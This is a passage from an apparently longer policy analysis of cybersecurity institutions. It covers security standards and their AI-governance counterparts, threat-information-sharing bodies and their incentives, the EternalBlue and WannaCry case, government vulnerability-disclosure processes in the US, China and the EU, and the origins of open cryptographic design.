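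Other standards describe how an organisation should behave. ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005, requires a company to identify its security risks, choose measures against them, justify leaving out any of the 93 measures in the standard's catalogue, and keep reviewing the results. An outside auditor can certify that the company does this. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from 2014, is voluntary and offers no certification. Its current version sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The payment card companies took a stricter approach in 2004 with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It sets detailed technical rules that businesses accepting cards must follow by contract, and they can face penalties if they don't.

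The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its own basic security scheme, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers five controls, including firewalls and prompt updates. A difference this large is encouraging, but organisations that volunteer for a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

Evidence on individual security measures is more useful to a company deciding what to do. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were less than a fifth as likely to suffer a successful attack as those that did not. Self-selection is a problem here too, but a smaller one, because all the companies were buying insurance and the measures differed widely in their effect.

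Research on American hospitals gives some support to the charge that standards reward paperwork. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better in hospitals that built security into their daily work than in those that adopted it mainly for show. Kwon and Johnson (2014) found in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* that spending before a breach was associated with fewer later failures, but the benefit was smaller when outsiders had demanded the spending. Compulsory rules may therefore achieve less than the results of voluntary spending suggest.

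A certificate of compliance with the payment card rules is hard to interpret, because an assessment describes only the days on which the assessor looked. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had taken 40 million card numbers from its systems. Verizon, which investigates breaches, has reported that it never found a victim of card theft to be fully compliant at the time of the attack. But an investigator who knows that a breach occurred will usually find some rule that the company had broken, so Verizon's finding does not prove that the rules work, although their supporters take it as proof.

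Standards also change more slowly than attacks. PCI DSS long required users to change their passwords every 90 days. Researchers at the University of North Carolina showed in 2010 that an attacker who knew an old password could work out the next one within seconds for 41 per cent of the accounts they studied. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017. The card companies relaxed their rule only in 2022, and kept it for accounts protected only by a password. In the meantime, companies had to keep enforcing a rule of little value because assessors would check for it.

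Still, a minimum standard partly corrects the market failure that Anderson described. A buyer who cannot judge a supplier's security can at least ask for a certificate, and a bank or insurer can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one. A standard helps most when it requires specific measures that someone has checked against later losses.

### The copies for AI

AI governance has borrowed mainly from security's standards for conduct. In January 2023, NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which is modeled on its cybersecurity framework and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so its content depends partly on which administration is in office.

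ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how companies manage AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Companies can be certified against it, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google are among those that have been. An auditor confirms that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses the effects of its systems and corrects problems it finds, but the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

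The European standards are meant to have more force. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows them, such as software for screening job applicants, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation that October. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The rules would instead take effect no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

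Part of the delay comes from the fact that AI risk is hard to measure. NIST's framework lists the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk as one of the difficulties. Suppose two developers each promise to release a model only if it gives little help to attackers. One tests its model once on each of 50 tasks, while the other gives its model better tools and a hundred attempts at every task. The second is far more likely to discover a dangerous ability, but both can show an auditor a documented test, a threshold and a signature.

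Security had the same difficulty and reduced it in stages. CVE gave flaws common names in 1999, and CVSS added scores based on opinion in 2005. People could show how poorly those scores predicted attacks, and build EPSS to do better, only after sensors had recorded years of attacks under the CVE names. AI got its management standards first. It is unclear whether CVE numbers can describe a model's flaws at all, and nobody yet has a large public record linking AI models' test results to later harm. Without one, a regulator cannot check an AI risk score the way FIRST checked CVSS.

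## Do information-sharing bodies work?

Common names let organisations discuss the same flaw, but a bank under attack still has to decide whether to tell its rivals. In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the mostly private owners of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings with one another and with the government. This led to the creation of Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Financial firms opened the first in 1999, and 19 technology companies announced another in January 2001. The directive left each industry to design its own centre. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) noted in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* that some industries still had no fully established centre and that participation in the others was mixed.

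### Inside the financial sector's centre

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, is a non-profit with several thousand members, including banks, insurers and payment companies, in more than 70 countries. Members fund it through annual fees, and larger firms pay more.

Suppose an employee at one bank opens a malicious attachment. The bank's security staff find that the file contacts an unfamiliar server, and they send the centre indicators, which are technical traces that would let another firm recognise the same attack. These might include the file's digital fingerprint, the server's address, and the email's subject line and arrival time. The record leaves out customers' details and, if the bank prefers, the bank's name. Many sharing bodies use a common format called STIX, so that one firm's computers can read another's alerts.

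The bank also gives the alert a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the association behind CVSS.

| Marking | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people taking part in the exchange |
| Amber+Strict | People in their organisations who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public |
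| Clear | Anyone |

The markings are a convention, so a member that ignores them mainly risks its reputation and its place in the group. A strict marking makes a victim more willing to report, but it can keep the warning from firms that need it.

A member that receives the alert can block the server and the file. It should also check whether the attackers have already entered its network. The US Treasury's security centre does this by loading indicators into the system that stores its activity logs and searching for earlier matches, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies (IC OIG). If the Treasury's analysts discover a new threat, they write a warning for other agencies. A firm without such analysts may only read the alert.

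### Why firms keep quiet

Suppose two banks each discover one attack a month. Reporting it costs a bank $10,000 in staff time and legal review, and saves the other bank $30,000. If both report, each is $20,000 a month better off than if neither did. But whatever the other bank does, each saves $10,000 by staying silent, so neither reports.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that the problem remains even if reports cost nothing to write. In the paper's model, a firm that receives help spends less on its own security, so it has less knowledge to offer in return.

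In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from a partner directly replaces a firm's own spending. Say each bank would spend $100,000 on security if it were alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Every dollar that bank B spends is then worth 50 cents to bank A, and the other way round. Each bank therefore spends *x*, where

x + ½x = $100,000

so *x* is about $66,700, and both banks are as secure as before for a third less money. Now suppose A stops sharing. B has to go back to spending $100,000, and A, which still receives half of what B learns, needs to spend only $50,000.

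| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both share half | $66,700 | $66,700 |
| Only B shares | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Bank A saves another $16,700 by withholding its own reports. Bank B then gets nothing in return for sharing, so it will stop too if sharing causes it any trouble, and both banks will be back where they started. Gordon and colleagues concluded that neither firm would share without some added incentive.

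In their model, sharing can also make firms less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared knowledge cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose. Its customers might not be, since the model leaves out losses to outsiders.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then care about everyone's security as much as its own. But the sharing body would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk, which no ISAC could realistically do.

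Repeated dealings offer a more practical solution. In the first example, a silent bank gains $10,000 this month but loses $20,000 in every later month if its partner stops reporting in response. This works only if the partner notices the silence, and in a group of thousands, nobody can tell whether a quiet member is holding something back or has nothing to report.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic because they consider sales as well as costs. In their model, sharing makes customers more confident in the whole industry, so they buy more, and it reduces the pressure on rivals to cut prices. These gains are larger for big firms and in industries where customers can easily switch between products. Sharing by one firm can then encourage the other to share more.

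They also describe conditions in which sharing benefits firms less. A firm that customers already regard as safer may lose that advantage by helping its rivals, and a rival whose costs fall with each sale can undercut the firm that helped it. Shared information can also leak. In January 2003 the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, accusing it of passing NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties.

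The model fits the early success of the financial centre, since banks are large and sell similar products. But regulators also press banks to take security seriously, so competition may not be the main reason for that success. Customers may object to an arrangement that keeps prices up, which helps explain why companies worry about competition law when their security staff meet.

### What the 2015 Act protects

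Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles to sharing with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies that follow the Act's terms cannot be sued for monitoring their own systems or sharing indicators. Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law. Federal and state agencies do not have to release it in response to public-records requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

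Lawyers at WilmerHale write in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) that the Act limits regulators' use of shared information for enforcement and lets companies keep their legal privilege over what they share. Its liability protection does not cover running defensive measures, such as software that blocks an attack. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients have no duty to act on what they learn.

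Privacy critics objected in 2015 that companies might hand over personal information along with the indicators, and that the government might use it for other purposes. The Act therefore requires companies to remove personal details unrelated to a threat. According to Lawfare, Congress also gave the law an expiry date because of these concerns.

Agencies told the inspectors general that they knew of no harm to anyone's privacy in 2023 or 2024. This is reassuring, but it relies largely on the agencies' own accounts. Senior prosecutors at the Justice Department could not recall using any shared information as evidence, so the fear that the Act would become a tool for criminal investigations looks exaggerated. But the department does not track how often prosecutors use such information.

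The Act expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days (JD Supra, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). A renewal signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*). Congress then extended it to 11 December 2026, using the wording in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

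On 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, the House introduced a bill that would extend it again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

Most of those involved want a longer renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, and that the House version of the annual defence bill includes one but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long extension that doesn't also bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the acronym CISA with the Act,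 and Senator Gary Peters accuses him of confusing the two. Paul is due to leave the chair in January, and his expected successor, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

The lapses were also a rough test of how much the law matters. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that companies were telling the government less during the first lapse. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). This is one person's impression, but it suggests that legal protection matters more for starting to share information than for continuing. The Justice Department told the inspectors general that even while the law was in force, some companies still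 feared antitrust trouble, despite the exemption the Act had given them since 2015.

Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act for a few years and then update its definitions, for instance to cover "distillation" attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. President Trump's AI task force discussed a related problem on 12 November but adopted no new rule. Members considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

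### The federal feed

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving indicators. The system, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016 and is free to join. A participant signs an agreement and connects its security equipment to a server, which sends and receives indicators without anyone having to read them.

The department's inspector general reviewed the system in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

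| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number fell in 2022 mostly because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came from one private company, which supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The 10.3 million also overstates how much was shared, because it adds the two collections together and the company contributed more than four million items to each.

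Running the feed costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant. The cost per user is lower because some participants are ISACs, which can pass indicators on to their members. The ten participants who answered the inspector general's questions found the feed useful, but 125 others did not reply.

Recipients had trouble using the indicators they received, so sharing more would not have solved the problem. They told CISA that they struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their industry. The Commerce Department said many lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre received some from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) had found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, as the volume was reaching its peak.

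Secrecy can also make information less useful. Treasury officials said that warnings from other agencies were usually classified, and that declassified versions often arrived without context. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it decided the cost outweighed any likely successes.

### Feeds that barely overlap

Commercial feeds have a related weakness, in that they overlap little. In 2020 Xander Bouwman of Delft University of Technology and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors of threat intelligence. Across the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the feeds shared an average of only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of their indicators per group. When an indicator was in both feeds, it appeared in the second about a month after the first. The two feeds also had almost no indicators in common with four large free ones.

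If each vendor found indicators at random, the share of one vendor's list that also appeared on the other's would equal the other's coverage of all the indicators there were to find. An overlap of 4 per cent would then mean that the second vendor had found about 4 per cent of the total. The vendors' real coverage is probably higher, because they have different customers and watch different networks. Even so, a company that buys one feed should not assume that it will hear about most attacks.

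Low overlap is also an argument for sharing, because each organisation sees things the others miss. But combining feeds produces more alerts to check, and the customers Bouwman's team interviewed cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. A short list of indicators that apply to a particular industry may therefore be more useful than a nearly complete list.

### Losing the states' centre

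An organisation with few security staff needs a sharing body that does some of this sorting for it. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) has served American state and local governments since 2003. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and for years federal funding made membership free.

CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security in 2025 and now offers local governments grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). MS-ISAC began charging for membership. In a 2024 survey, 80 per cent of the local governments that responded had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A town whose only technology employee also handles routine IT support gains a lot from having someone else watch for threats, but it may find a fee hard to justify and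 has few discoveries to share in return.

The largest companies can organise themselves. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and others launched an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, as some operators were losing faith in federal help (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's finding that big firms gain most from sharing. A purely voluntary system is therefore likely to neglect small public bodies, even though an attack on a county's emergency services can harm people who had no say in its security budget.

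The Center for Internet Security is now testing OpenAI's technology to help these governments find flaws and decide which to fix first.

### When sharing works

In May 2018, researchers at Cisco discovered VPNFilter, malicious software that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries. They warned the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance before publishing, so these rival security companies had protection ready for their customers when the news came out. The FBI meanwhile seized an internet address that the software used to fetch its more dangerous parts.

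The alliance has a few dozen members and requires each to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence, which addresses the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues described. The group is also small enough for members to see who is contributing. Members also knew one another well enough to trust rivals with an unpublished discovery. The FBI's seizure probably did more than the early warning to disrupt VPNFilter, but the warning gave the companies time to protect customers before the attackers could react.

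In Denmark, critical infrastructure companies own and pay for a similar body, SektorCERT, which also monitors its members' internet traffic. On 1 May 2023 it told them to install a patch for a serious flaw in a widely used firewall. Ten days later, attackers used that flaw against 16 energy companies at once and broke into 11. SektorCERT saw the pattern across its sensors, which no single company could have done, and helped the victims shut the attackers out the same day. Further attacks followed later that month, and some companies temporarily cut themselves off from the internet, but customers kept their power and heat.

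SektorCERT's account probably overstates how deliberate the episode was, because the security company Forescout later concluded that the second wave was part of indiscriminate attacks on unpatched firewalls. The break-ins did happen, though, and the response was quick.

The May warning was not enough by itself. Some companies did not know they owned one of the firewalls. Others assumed that a new firewall came with the latest software or that their supplier would install the patch. SektorCERT succeeded on 11 May because it could see which members were in trouble and call them with specific instructions.

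A sharing body therefore needs to be small enough for members to know and trust one another, or to split into groups of that size. It should expect contributions from members able to make them, and send the rest warnings they have the staff to use. The federal feed asked for no contributions and sent the same stream to banks, hospitals and government departments. It lost participants even though it offered legal protection and free membership.

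## When do governments keep a flaw secret?

A bank that learns of a new flaw from a sharing body will use the warning to protect itself. A government also defends its citizens' computers, but its intelligence agencies and police forces break into other people's, and they need unfixed flaws to do so. Someone who reports a flaw to a government may therefore be helping it attack.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government systems, built a hacking tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

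They told Microsoft only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool, according to a news report reposted by Malware News. Events then moved quickly:

- On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch.
- On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a worm that used a modified version of the tool to spread, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom.

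SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reports that WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reports that the infections spanned at least 150 countries.

The attack began 59 days after the patch came out. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which the patch covered, so their owners could have prevented the infection. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, although the service's technology body had told them in March and April to install the patch. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, a more destructive attack called NotPetya also used EternalBlue and hit machines that were still unpatched. This part of the harm came from the patch gap, and it could have followed the disclosure of any serious Windows flaw.

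The NSA's secrecy itself did harm, because it left Windows users without a patch for five years, during which anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. At the RAND study's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of someone finding it in that time was about 25 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year it was 67 per cent. A patch in 2012 would also have reached Windows XP users automatically and free of charge. Microsoft ended general support for XP in April 2014, and in 2017 it gave those users a free patch only after WannaCry had struck.

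The theft also gave criminals a working attack tool. No comparable attack took place in the month after the patch, when they had only the patch to study. WannaCry came 28 days after they got the tool. The NSA had not told the public how serious the flaw was, so administrators had little reason to treat the patch as more urgent than other critical updates.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the theft to the US military having Tomahawk missiles stolen. Smith had an interest in blaming the NSA, since the flaw was in Microsoft's product. His comparison also leaves out that users could protect their computers by installing a patch, a defense that has no equivalent for a stolen missile.

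### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of government agencies. The government created the process in 2010 but revealed it only in 2014, while denying reports that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*) that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held. The NSA was already using EternalBlue by then, so for years it may have been the only judge of whether to keep the underlying flaw secret.

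The White House published a new charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The review board has members from ten bodies. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, use flaws in their operations. The Departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury have more interest in defence, while Justice and Homeland Security have reasons to want both to use flaws and to defend against them. The State Department, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also have seats. No member represents software companies or the public. The NSA runs the secretariat.

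An agency that discovers a zero-day submits it for review and recommends whether to disclose it. The other agencies have five days to object, and the board votes if they cannot agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to tell the vendor. Otherwise the board reconsiders the flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that a foreign government or criminals are exploiting it.

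The charter gives four groups of criteria:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Operations:** how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement, and whether another method would work.
- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.
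- **International relations:** how other countries would react.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it does not specify how much weight to give each criterion. A government board is also likely to know less about the risk than the flawed product's vendor. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even vendors find the risk hard to judge, because they do not know how many medical devices or bank machines contain their code.

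An agency does not have to submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, though it must tell the board's chair that the flaw exists. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then announced that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The exception for non-disclosure agreements gives an agency that wants to avoid review a reason to buy flaws instead of looking for them.

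The only published count is for fiscal year 2023. ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had earlier decided to keep secret. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 flaws vendors have patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. It also did not publish how many flaws the government kept secret.

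Officials have claimed in the past that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that was true of new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures imply about 32 submissions and at most about three new secrets. That count leaves out flaws that bypass the board and those kept from earlier years. The percentage also counts an obscure bug the same as one like EternalBlue, although agencies have the most reason to keep flaws that work on the most computers.

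### The arguments over keeping flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that keeping some flaws secret lets the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). If rediscovery is as rare as RAND's figures suggest, rivals will seldom be using the same flaws, so disclosing one will seldom hinder their attacks. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) summarises an Atlantic Council report which suggests that the United States should strengthen its supply of exploits to keep up with China. Police also use hacking to get into suspects' phones when encryption blocks them. Using an existing flaw against one suspect is less dangerous to everyone else than requiring manufacturers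 to build in a new one.

Critics answer that the people who benefit from a secret flaw are not the ones at risk. The NSA gained the intelligence from EternalBlue, while hospitals suffered much of the damage, the same mismatch Anderson found in the software market. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* adds that many American national security and infrastructure systems ran the vulnerable software. Using a flaw can also reveal it to the target. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group may have captured the tools during an NSA attack.

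The case for secrecy is therefore reasonable when an agency needs a flaw for a short time against a particular target and few people in its own country use the product, but very weak when the agency keeps a flaw in most of the world's office computers secret for five years. The charter's criteria allow for this difference, but outsiders cannot tell whether the board applies them.

AI could further weaken the case for secrecy. If defenders with AI tools find the same flaws sooner, a secret flaw loses its value faster and is more likely to be in an enemy's hands too. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that vendors may eventually remove flaws faster than governments can collect them. But maintainers are falling behind for now, so agencies may have more flaws to choose from. Jason Healey of Columbia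 University and Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the VEP. Its board gives ten agencies several days to consider each flaw, so it could hardly handle thousands.

The government can also change the process without Congress, because only the duty to report to the intelligence committees is law. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could easily reverse the presumption in favour of disclosure.

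### China's 48-hour rule

The VEP covers flaws that the US government finds or buys. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies doing business in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, explains that researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release code that demonstrates an attack.

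Log4Shell was an early test of the reporting duty. Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the duty also covers flaws that researchers find in other companies' code. If Alibaba had met a 48-hour deadline, the ministry would have known by 26 November, two weeks before the CVE record became public, which is enough time to protect China's networks or attack other networks.

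The ministry must pass reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. CNCERT/CC shares reports from its own database with partners that include a contractor for the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

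The intelligence service also runs a separate database with 151 partner companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The calculation doesn't show how many flaws the service actually receives.

The evidence that China uses the reports for attacks is strong but mostly indirect. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence service's database had delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers were using them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rule a likely cause, but had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, published a few hundred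 flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. They suspect the ministry is not passing reports on to vendors. One foreign company told them it was submitting flaws in its own products while receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

The rule may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists. Few of the companies in Pauley and colleagues' study had that advantage.

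### Europe's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. The products covered include baby monitors, smartwatches and apps, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duty also applies to open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they help develop a product.

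In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law, more than fifty security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could use and hackers could steal. They also feared that early reporting would disrupt work on fixes and discourage researchers from telling vendors about flaws. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks, and a reporting deadline of 72 hours after a fix was available.

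The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but restricted what manufacturers report and who sees it. The Act's definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's private report does not trigger the duty to report. This excludes nearly all flaws, because attackers use few of them. The early warning also needs little technical detail.

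A manufacturer files its report with one national response team and ENISA through a shared platform. The response team normally forwards the report to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this on security grounds, for example while the manufacturer finishes a fix. A 2026 regulation sets out when a team may delay. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only basic facts about the product and the attack.

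These safeguards answer much of the objection. At least one attacker already knows about any flaw that manufacturers have to report, so keeping it from defenders is less valuable than it would be for a newly discovered flaw. But an intelligence service could still learn from a report about a flaw that only one rival had been using. The Act omits the ban on offensive use that the experts requested, and a central platform is an obvious target for spies.

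### Designing a reporting law

A reporting law has to specify who receives the reports. Sending them to a civilian agency helps only if the agency can refuse to pass them on to intelligence services. China's industry ministry is civilian, but it has to share what it learns with bodies linked to an intelligence service. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public on cyber defence, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. This gives defenders access to expert knowledge, but vendors have to trust the agency to keep its defensive work separate from its intelligence work.

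The law should also limit what recipients may do with a report. Banning offensive use would make misuse illegal, but misuse would still be hard to detect because an agency can claim that it found the flaw independently. Collecting less information is more dependable than a ban. A government can often warn hospitals to disconnect a product without knowing how the attack works, and can leave the exploit with the vendor until a fix is ready.

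Someone outside the receiving agency then has to check that the agency follows the rules. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, uses WannaCry and NotPetya to show how the government's interests conflict when it uses hacking tools. An auditor with access to secret records could compare the date of each report with any later use of the flaw by the same government. A log of everyone who opened a report would help trace leaks. The public could at least see how many flaws the government received, kept and passed on, and how long it kept them. The US government has published only one of those figures, for a single year.

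The same choices arise in laws that require AI developers to report incidents, and they arose in 2026 when AI companies told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography.

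## Why do cryptographers publish attacks on their own systems?

Cryptographers design the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. They invite rivals to attack their published designs, following a rule from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. He wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a complete description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, has to stay hidden.

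Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for arguing that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. An army that loses a key can pick another the same day, but it cannot quickly replace a system that thousands of soldiers have learned, and the enemy might capture any of those soldiers. Modern cryptographers add that almost anyone can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves. A designer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a cipher is secure, and cryptographers trust a cipher only after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

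Secret designs also tend to leak. The Dutch company NXP kept secret the cipher in its Mifare Classic chips, which many cities used in travel cards, but researchers reconstructed it from the chip and had broken it by 2008. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop one university from publishing its attack, and the court refused.

### When openness helps

Publishing a design helps both defenders and attackers find its flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson showed that under ideal conditions these two effects cancel out. In his model of a large system with many flaws, the remaining flaws become harder to find as testing continues. After *t* hours of testing, anyone who keeps looking finds roughly *K*/*t* flaws per hour, where *K* is a constant for that system.

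Suppose *K* is 10 and outsiders have tested an open system for 10,000 hours. An attacker finds flaws at a rate of 10 / 10,000, or one every 1,000 hours. Now suppose the owner hides the design, which makes every search five times slower. The testers' 10,000 hours uncover only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have in the open system, so more flaws remain. An attacker who could read the design would find one every 200 hours. But the attacker cannot read it either, so finding one takes five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.

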